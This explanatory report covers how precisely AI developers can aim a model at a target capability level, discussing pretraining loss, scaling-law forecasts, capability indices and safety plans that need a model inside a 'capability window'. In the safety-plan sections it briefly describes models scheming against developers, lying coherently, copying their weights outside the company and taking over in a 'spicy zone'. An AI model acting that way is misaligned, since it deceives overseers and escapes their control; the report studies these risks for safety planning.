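# How precisely AI developers can aim a model at a target capability level

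## What it means to aim a model at a capability level

Aiming a large AI model at a capability level means choosing its size, training data and amount of computing power so that the finished model's capability is close to a level set in advance. The developer chooses these inputs directly but has to test the model to find out how capable it is.

Precision matters because some safety plans call for a model capable enough to do a hard job, such as AI safety research, but not so capable that people can no longer check or correct it. Without such a plan, a developer usually has no reason to mind a model that turns out stronger than intended. A plan's capability window is the range between the least capability it needs and the most it can safely handle. Ending up with a model above the window is an overshoot, and ending up with one below it is an undershoot. The targeting error is the difference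 between the intended capability level and the finished model's level. Whether a given targeting error does any harm depends on how wide the window is.

### Three stages that set a model's ability

The first stage is pretraining. The developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

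In pretraining, the developer chooses the number of parameters, the training text, the amount of computation ("compute") and many details of the training algorithm. Some of these choices are hard to quantify. For instance, in distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. So even at this stage, two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a lot in ability.

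Post-training is everything that follows pretraining. The developer typically shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well, such as a correct proof or code that passes its tests. The developer chooses the tasks, the scoring method and the length of training, but has to discover afterwards which abilities grew, by how much, and whether the gains spread to unrewarded tasks.

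Post-training used to matter less. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, and the amount of pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for ability. Reasoning models, which came later, learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while OpenAI's o1 got 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than a tenth of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

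Part of o1's gain came from thinking longer about each question, which belongs to the third stage, when people use the model. The choices at this stage are the tools the model can use (such as a web browser or a place to run code), the token budget (how much text it may produce while working), and the scaffold (the software that gives it the task and relays its actions). Claude Code, a scaffold from the AI company Anthropic, makes the company's Claude model much better at programming without further training. Developers have less control over this stage than over the other two, because customers build their own scaffolds and may keep improving them long after the model's release.

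Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that people use to bring out what a model can do. Every test of a model includes some. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine of METR, the evaluation group that published it. METR's staff first try a new model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task of a larger set and check that it had enough tokens to finish, since the score would otherwise understate what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what the same model does with better elicitation.

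### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is measured by loss, the one quantity in this subject with a simple definition. Developers run the model on text that was not in the training data and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. The loss at each word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is zero if the model was certain of the word and large if the word was unexpected. Pretraining loss is the average over all the words (strictly, tokens), and lower is better.

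Suppose the text is "Rain fell all night". After "Rain" the model gives "fell" a probability of 1/4, after "Rain fell" it gives "all" 1/8, and after "Rain fell all" it gives "night" 1/2. The three losses are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69, and their average is 1.39. Raising *e*, the base of natural logarithms, to that power gives the model's perplexity, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four words. A better model might give the same three words 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for an average loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, and the loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

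Real measurements use far more text. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. Using the same text for every model makes the scores comparable. Scores from different companies are harder to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the number depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer, harder predictions to make, so the average changes even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

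Loss is useful for aiming a model because developers can measure it during training. It can also help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But loss is an average over everything in the text, and it reflects nothing that happens in reinforcement learning. Even an extremely capable model can have infinite loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of one that never uses the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any word containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite.

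### Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons

Measuring what a model can do requires testing it on tasks. A benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and results are usually reported as a percentage. Benchmarks are concrete and cheap to run, but each tests only a narrow set of abilities. A benchmark's scores also don't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones when every model scores near zero or every good model scores near 100%.

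A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 of them. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Say one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their results on B show which model is stronger, and that in turn helps to show how much harder C is than A. With enough overlaps of this kind, a statistical fit can estimate every model's capability and every test's difficulty together, in the same units. The formula that connects them is

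expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as models improve. If C equals D, the expected score is exactly 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. On WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper slope, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

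The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them, with a range of uncertainty. Equal steps should stand for equal gains anywhere on the scale, and there is no top score. A developer using the index as a target may see an old model's score shift slightly although the model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI refits the statistical model behind the index whenever new results come in. A specialised model can also score low while being very capable in its own field, so a model could meet a low target and still be dangerous in that field.

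A time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It hires skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, which for GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than people need. The 50% is an average across tasks: on those that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November,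 according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The index and the time horizon can be roughly converted into each other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. This gives a rough sense of how large a miss of a few points would be, though not of how far to trust either measure on a single model.

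### Four places where the aim can go wrong

Between a plan for a model and a verdict on the finished one, error can enter in four ways.

Before an expensive run, the developer trains smaller models, fits a formula relating their loss to their size, data and compute (a scaling law), and extrapolates to predict the large model's loss. The actual loss may be higher or lower than predicted.

Even a developer who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would not know from that what the model could do. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer can use a second formula to predict test scores from loss, but it has to be fit to results from models that already exist.

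Post-training and later elicitation change a model's capability level again, possibly by a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone who knew only the loss would have expected them to be equally capable, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are on what *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes as Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, or AECI.

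Finally, the developer may mismeasure the result. This changes what the developer believes about the model, and therefore what the developer does next, but not the model itself. Measurement errors also affect the earlier steps, since any formula for predicting ability from loss depends on the measured scores of older models.

To see how these combine, suppose a developer aims for 150 on the index. The loss is slightly better than forecast, which adds 1 point. The model is 2 points more capable than expected from its loss, and post-training adds 4 points more than planned. The finished system is at 157, a targeting error of 7 points. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, it can handle tasks more than two and a half times as long as intended. But the tests score the system 3 points too low, so the developer sees 154 and thinks it missed by 4.

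The errors could equally have cancelled, so a direct hit would be only weak evidence that the method is accurate. If the errors are independent and their typical sizes are the 1, 2, 4 and 3 points of the example, the typical gap between the target and the final test score is the square root of 1 + 4 + 16 + 9, or about 5.5 points. Predicting the loss perfectly would reduce that gap only to 5.4 points, while halving the uncertainty about post-training would reduce it to 4.2. High accuracy at one step therefore helps little if another step has a much larger error, and the case of GPT-4o and o3 is a reason to suspect that post-training is the step with the larger error.

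### When a level will arrive, and what one model will do

Many published forecasts of AI progress predict when AI will reach some level, which is a different question from how precisely a developer can aim a model at one. These forecasts usually plot past results against time and extend the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with four measures of capability, fitting several candidate curves to the historical data and comparing how well each predicts data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

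Such a curve reflects whatever drove progress, including budgets, discoveries and release schedules, and it can bend when any of them changes. For example, Cotra and colleagues estimate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have meant allowing a year for a drop that now takes less than two months.

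That would have been a bad miss on the date, but it isn't evidence of how well OpenAI's staff, who knew each model's size, data and algorithms before training it, had predicted its loss. Conversely, a company could forecast its own next model to within a point and have no idea when a competitor will match it. A safety plan that depends on landing inside a capability window needs a forecast for that particular model. The developer making that forecast knows the model's design, which someone extending a public trend line usually does not. But one unusual model has little effect on a trend drawn through many, whereas the developer has to be right about a single system that nobody has built before.

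## Safety plans that need a model inside a capability range

Safety plans that cap a model's capability come from people who expect AI to become too capable for humans to supervise. They hope to get a lot of help from it before then, mostly with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

### The plans and their bounds

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the company's goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to run this system on vast amounts of compute and use it, step by step, to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team. The team was given four years to finish and 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then.

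The announcement doesn't define "human-level". Asked about the term in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that a model's skills don't match a person's. In 2023, models were already far better than people at recalling facts but worse at arithmetic. Leike instead set the lower bound by the share of alignment research tasks the system could take over, ideally 99% or 99.9%. If people still do 1% of the work at their own speed, the whole job can go at most a hundred times faster.

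The upper bound depended on how good a model was at a few specific skills, which for Leike included keeping up a coherent lie and breaking through security to copy its weights to a computer outside the company. Leike proposed measuring these skills directly and comparing them with how much the model helped with research.

OpenAI did not say what it would do with a model that turned out too strong. A footnote to the announcement says only that if the team could not become highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help others plan. Leike also told Filan that his own work was on making the system trustworthy, while plenty of other people were trying to make models smart enough, which he thought would "definitely happen". He didn't want the most capable researcher OpenAI could build, and was willing to give up some ability in exchange for trust. But the basic level of ability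 would come from the company's ordinary efforts to train stronger models. The plan, as Leike described it, needed a model within a certain capability range, but his team was not responsible for hitting that range.

OpenAI never got far enough to find out whether that mattered. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, Leike after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised compute and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Tech Brew relays a later *New Yorker* report that the real share was about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute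 (MIRI), who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the same goal is also a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes tighter bounds for a much larger handover. The AI systems would do almost all the work of building their successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with risks from other AI projects, while people kept the power to correct them or shut them down. The lower bound is a system about as good as the top human experts at safety research, with comparable judgement, including on messy conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check. The upper bound is only a little higher. The systems could be much faster and more numerous than those experts,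 but not qualitatively smarter.

Above that level, a smarter system is more likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while working against them. Its work is also harder to check, people have less chance of stopping it if it turns on them, and a thief or rogue employee could do more damage with it. Redwood Research gives little weight to the time a smarter system would save. Systems at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, and the slow part would be the months that people need to prepare a safe handover.

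A model that falls short of the lower bound can still do part of the work, with people doing what it does badly. Overshooting is more serious, even for a developer with good tests for scheming. If the model is too capable to control, the tests might show that it is scheming and the developer might deploy it anyway. Redwood Research also acknowledges that nobody really knows what level would suffice, and that a developer in a rush probably wouldn't be confident of hitting a specific target.

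*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, early 2025) describes a "Goldilocks Zone" between two capability thresholds. A system in this zone can deliver a significant part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, but lacks the combinations of abilities that would let it do catastrophic harm that nobody could interrupt. Each ability is a separate dimension, so a system can be very strong in some and weak in others. A drug-discovery assistant, for example, would need to understand the scientific literature and design laboratory tests, but should not be good at persuading people or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere.

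Under Bounded AI, developers who aren't sure that a system is below the upper threshold must be able to notice harmful effects early and stop it. Mateusz, who wrote the proposal at the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks people could probably still interrupt some systems that are too capable to be safe without supervision, which would give a margin of error. But they would have to understand the field the system works in well enough to recognise trouble. Mateusz therefore excludes alignment research as a whole, which is the job OpenAI and Redwood Research had in mind, and allows only subtasks that people can reliably check.

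### Whether there is a window

Despite this disagreement, the plans rest on the same four premises: there is a range of capability in which AI is useful enough and safe enough, the range is wide enough to aim at, a developer can build a model that falls within it, and the developer can stay there long enough to get the work done while rivals keep advancing.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a range the "sweet spot". AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle AI safely, but have no way to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, can therefore raise the ceiling of the range without any change to the model. Carlsmith calls the range above it the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to. An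 overshoot into this zone isn't automatically a disaster, but it makes safety depend on the model already being aligned, and the model was supposed to help solve alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that alignment research has such a window. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment is too hard for a merely human-level AI, which would say so if it were honest. In their view, solving it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, which nobody could trust without having already solved alignment. If they are right, the research requires more capability than is safe. Scher and colleagues argue more cautiously that early human-level systems may not be able to solve these problems quickly, and that stronger systems would have a better chance but also carry more risk.

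One reply is that the work may not need a genius. If a developer could trust an AI system with the kind of machine-learning project that takes a person a year, thousands of copies working in parallel might achieve more than any genius could. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Leike thought the copies wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could break research into small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires having the larger goal in mind. Leike agreed, but thought people could supply the goal in the instructions, without training the system to pursue anything over several years.

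Many copies of a modest system could be enough if alignment research consists of a very large number of ordinary problems, and the bottom of the window would then be fairly low. But if it depends on an idea that no present researcher is able to have, a hundred thousand researchers of the same quality may not find it either. Copies also affect the top of the window, because a developer would have to judge whether the whole group is safe when it works at full speed. That is harder than judging whether one copy behaves well in a test, and Leike accepted that nobody could look over all the work of "millions of virtual human equivalents".

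### How wide the window might be

Soon after OpenAI announced its plan, Mowshowitz objected mainly that it didn't solve the hard problem of how a less capable system can align a more capable one, and that flaws would probably carry over from each system to the next. He also argued that the target range was narrow at best, because a model below human intelligence would not be useful enough for the job and OpenAI would not be able to align one above it. OpenAI might also overshoot the range without realising it. Mowshowitz doubted whether a "human level" exists at all for systems whose strengths are so different from people's.

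But if the useful abilities and the dangerous ones are different, a developer can try to strengthen the first without the second. A model that knows more facts than any person, for example, "isn't particularly scary", as Leike told Filan. Suppose the two kinds of ability normally rise together and the window is 10 index points wide. If the developer can hold the dangerous abilities back by 5 points relative to the useful ones, the window widens to 15. Redwood Research recommends something like this. It suggests extra work on abilities that safety research needs and that AI companies might neglect, such as careful reasoning about confusing conceptual problems, so that AI can take over safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones.

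To some extent, a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Mateusz points out that OpenAI's o1 reasoned much better than GPT-4o but did worse on some language tasks, and that it could answer doctoral-level questions but not play perfect tic-tac-toe. AlphaFold is a more extreme case, since it has helped biologists greatly and isn't going to cause a catastrophe on its own. These examples are from early 2025 or before, and even then Mateusz wasn't sure how long such gaps would last. They are also weak evidence about the abilities that matter most here. As Filan pointed out to Leike, an alignment researcher has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. It is hard to see how a developer could train a model to have all those abilities without also making it able to deceive its overseers.

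Uneven abilities could also narrow the window or close it. Carlsmith worries that AI may be able to automate capabilities research long before it is much help with safety. Redwood Research raises the possibility that people can't safely hand over to a system until it can learn a new subject from as little experience as top human experts need. If that system could also train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, it might soon be superhuman at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses, without much confidence, that the handover could happen before AI learns that efficiently.

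So whether unevenness helps depends on which skills models gain first. Leike called this an empirical question and said the order was very hard to know in advance.

### Landing a model in it

According to Scher and colleagues, researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and they would rather have governments set conservative limits on training than risk overshooting. The usual reason for hope is that progress may be continuous. If a little more training produces only a little more capability, a developer can get some idea from each model of what the next will be like, and can stop partway.

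Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, predicts that kind of transition, a messy period of years or even decades in which AI is somewhat better than people at most economically useful tasks and people get to practise managing it. AI would master progressively harder tasks, but not all of its own development in one generation. The forecast of years or decades now looks like the essay's weakest part, because it predates the reasoning models to which Epoch AI attributes the later acceleration in capabilities.

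The same essay explains why progress on a task can be sudden. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many such layers, so small differences in skill can produce large differences in results. Second Thoughts concludes that AI may go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation, as it did at some tasks between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Alignment research is also a large project, so a capability index could rise smoothly while the ability that the plan depends on changed abruptly.

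A developer also has to recognise when its model has reached the window. Carlsmith mentions the worry that this will be too difficult, and Redwood Research thinks it could be hard to time a slowdown correctly even if everyone agreed to one.

### Staying there while rivals advance

Getting a model into the target capability window is of little use if the safety work takes longer than the developer stays in the window. If a developer lands a model in the middle of a 10-point window and its models are gaining 5 points every four months, it will reach the top of the window in four months unless it slows down. Carlsmith describes the fear that developers will "blow through the sweet spot so fast it doesn't matter".

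A model that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, which adds to the problem. Leike raised this himself when talking to Filan, and answered that a large pretraining run takes months, during which the alignment team could keep using the existing system. He also thought that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, since far fewer people were working on alignment. That second argument assumes that both fields would get equal amounts of automated labor, but a company could easily give most of the automated researchers' computing time to capabilities. OpenAI's handling of the 20% of computing power it promised for alignment gives reason to worry about this.

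If a company can hold back only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so inside the sweet spot, where AI can help make good use of the time. But he also says people are right to be sceptical of a developer who races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. One reason is that rivals could catch up during a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without making others comply, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

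Whether six months is enough depends on how much work there is to do. Redwood Research guesses that, after a well-prepared handover, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month. This is partly because the systems could gain more time, for instance by helping to negotiate with rival countries. People who expect alignment to take decades would find this far too optimistic. Redwood Research also accepts that competition can sometimes make it less dangerous overall for a developer to go beyond the level at which it is confident a model is aligned. A developer who is losing a race would then have a reason to raise the top of the capability range.

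### The chance of a hit

Suppose that the targeting error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation *s*. About two-thirds of models then land within *s* of the target. A developer who aims at the middle of a window of width *w* hits it whenever the error is less than *w*/2 in either direction. The chance of that is

P(hit) = 2Φ(*w*/2*s*) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *x*. If *w* is 2*s*, for instance, Φ(1) is 0.841 and the chance of a hit is 68%.

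The table assumes, purely for illustration, that *s* is 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses Epoch AI's rough conversion, in which a model's time horizon doubles with every 5 points.

| Width of the window | Width in index points | Time horizon at the top, compared with the bottom | Chance of a hit | Chance of an overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 5 | 2 times as long | 38% | 31% |
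| 2*s* | 10 | 4 times as long | 68% | 16% |
| 3*s* | 15 | 8 times as long | 87% | 7% |
| 4*s* | 20 | 16 times as long | 95% | 2% |

Nobody has measured *w*. Mateusz lists the zone's size, and whether it exists, as open questions. Finding the bottom of the zone requires knowing how capable a system must be to do alignment research well enough, which is hard to establish without a system that has done it. Finding the top by experiment would mean building systems that might be too dangerous. So even a developer who knew *s* exactly would not know which row of the table applied.

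Uncertainty about where the window is also lowers the chance of hitting it. If the developer's aim and its estimate of the window's midpoint have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined standard deviation is √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 points. The chance of hitting a 10-point window then falls from 68% to 52%.

Aiming at the middle gives the best chance of a hit, but it treats an overshoot and an undershoot as equally bad. Usually they are not. A developer can often train a weak model further, while an overshoot may be impossible to undo. If an overshoot costs *k* times as much as an undershoot, the lowest expected cost comes from aiming below the middle by a distance of

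*a* = (*s*²/*w*) ln *k*

At that point, lowering the target slightly would reduce the expected loss from overshoots by as much as it increased the expected loss from undershoots. Take a 10-point window with *s* = 5 and *k* = 10. The formula puts the target 5.8 points below the middle, slightly below the bottom of the window. The chance of an overshoot falls from 16% to 1.6%, but the chance of a hit also falls, from 68% to 42%, and the most likely result is a model too weak for the job. In a 20-point window with the same *s* and *k*, the target is only 2.9 points below the middle. The chance of an overshoot is then 0.5%, and the chance of a hit is still 92%.

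With a window only 5 points wide, the best target is so low that the model would land inside it about 3% of the time. A developer who took the consequences of missing the window seriously would therefore hardly be attempting the plan.

All these figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Real errors may have fatter tails. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of *s* in nine projects out of ten, but 4*s* in the tenth, where a new training method works far better or worse than expected. The chance of hitting a window 4*s* wide then drops from 95% to 90%, so misses are more than twice as common. Aiming low also gives less protection. In the example of the 10-point window, the chance of an overshoot rises from 1.6% to 4.4%. A developer may not notice that the tails are this fat, because there is a 59% chance that five projects would include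 none of the unusual kind, and an estimate of *s* from those five would reflect only the ordinary errors.

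## Predicting pretraining loss before a training run

A large pretraining run usually costs too much to repeat, so a developer who wants a particular loss has to work out beforehand what model size and amount of text will produce it. Developers usually do this by fitting a scaling law to the losses of smaller models.

### From small models to a forecast

The small models come in a range of sizes. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that they normally have to share an architecture and a source of training text, and differ only in the number of parameters and the amount of text. At each size, the developer can try several settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A badly tuned small model would distort the curve, so *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the run with the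 lowest loss for each combination of model size and amount of data.

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because ordinary text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as the model or the dataset grows.

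A computer then searches for the five constants that make the formula's predicted losses fit the measured ones most closely. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, and started the search from many different points in case one search stopped at a poor fit. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the training text cuts the data penalty by 18%.

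The last step is to put in the large model's numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

or a perplexity of about 7. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations: for each token, two per parameter to make the prediction and four to learn from it. For Chinchilla that comes to 5.9 × 10²³, nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets in the study.

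The same constants give a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Gopher used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but it had too many parameters for the amount of text. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two models, Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

### Why two early scaling laws disagreed

Gopher's balance of model size and training text followed the advice of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, and that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. (Jared Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended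 multiplying both by about 3.2.

If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, Kaplan and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. Starting from the same model size, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the two recommended sizes differ by a factor of almost five.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it was mostly wrong. They first reproduced the older result, getting an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size (the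 amount of text the model processes between updates). They then corrected the setup a step at a time:

- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute used by the model's last layer. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- They had also raised the learning rate from zero over the first 3,000 updates of every run, which took up too much of the training of small models. A shorter warm-up for small models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
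- Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, only took it to 0.57.
- Choosing the batch size and other optimizer settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

All three mistakes that mattered were worst for the smallest models. The missing last layer, for example, made up about 10% of the compute of the larger models in the study and about 90% of the smallest. Correcting the warm-up and optimizer settings greatly improved the loss of small models but hardly changed that of larger ones. So a developer can train the large model well and still get the forecast wrong, because poorly trained small models changed the slope of the curve used to predict its loss.

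### One set of runs, several forecasts

Even with a sound ladder, the fitting can go wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the data from Hoffmann's study, so they reconstructed 245 runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the rest, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

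Part of the difference came from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but a comment in their paper's source file gave 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from a fault in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the search stop before it found the best constants.

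The table gives the loss calculated from each set of constants for a model inside the ladder, for Chinchilla, and for a model that would take about 200 times Chinchilla's compute.

| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.58 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
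| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.79 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five outliers | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

Apart from the rounded version, the fits agree on the small model's loss to two decimal places. For the trillion-parameter model, the forecasts from Hoffmann's unrounded constants and the refit differ by more than 0.08. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 2.8 trillion tokens would reach the 1.88 that the refit forecasts for the trillion-parameter model, using about a fiftieth of the compute. Putting five of the 245 runs back into the refit moves its forecast by almost as much as the gap between the two fits.

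The data inside the ladder can't show which forecast is right, because over that range a curve with a higher floor and a steeper fall looks almost the same as one with a lower floor and a gentler fall. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported far more certainty, with a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent *a*. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

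The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data held up better than the loss figures. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best division with two methods that didn't use the formula, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter. With their faulty constants, the formula implied about 70 at Chinchilla's scale, but the refitted formula also gives about 20. A developer can therefore know a good way to divide compute and still be unsure what loss the model will reach.

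### Forecasts checked against the finished run

The best evidence comes from forecasts that developers made before they knew the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early one. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c. In this formula, the loss L depends only on compute C, and *c* is the floor. OpenAI measured loss on held-out code from its codebase. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's results.

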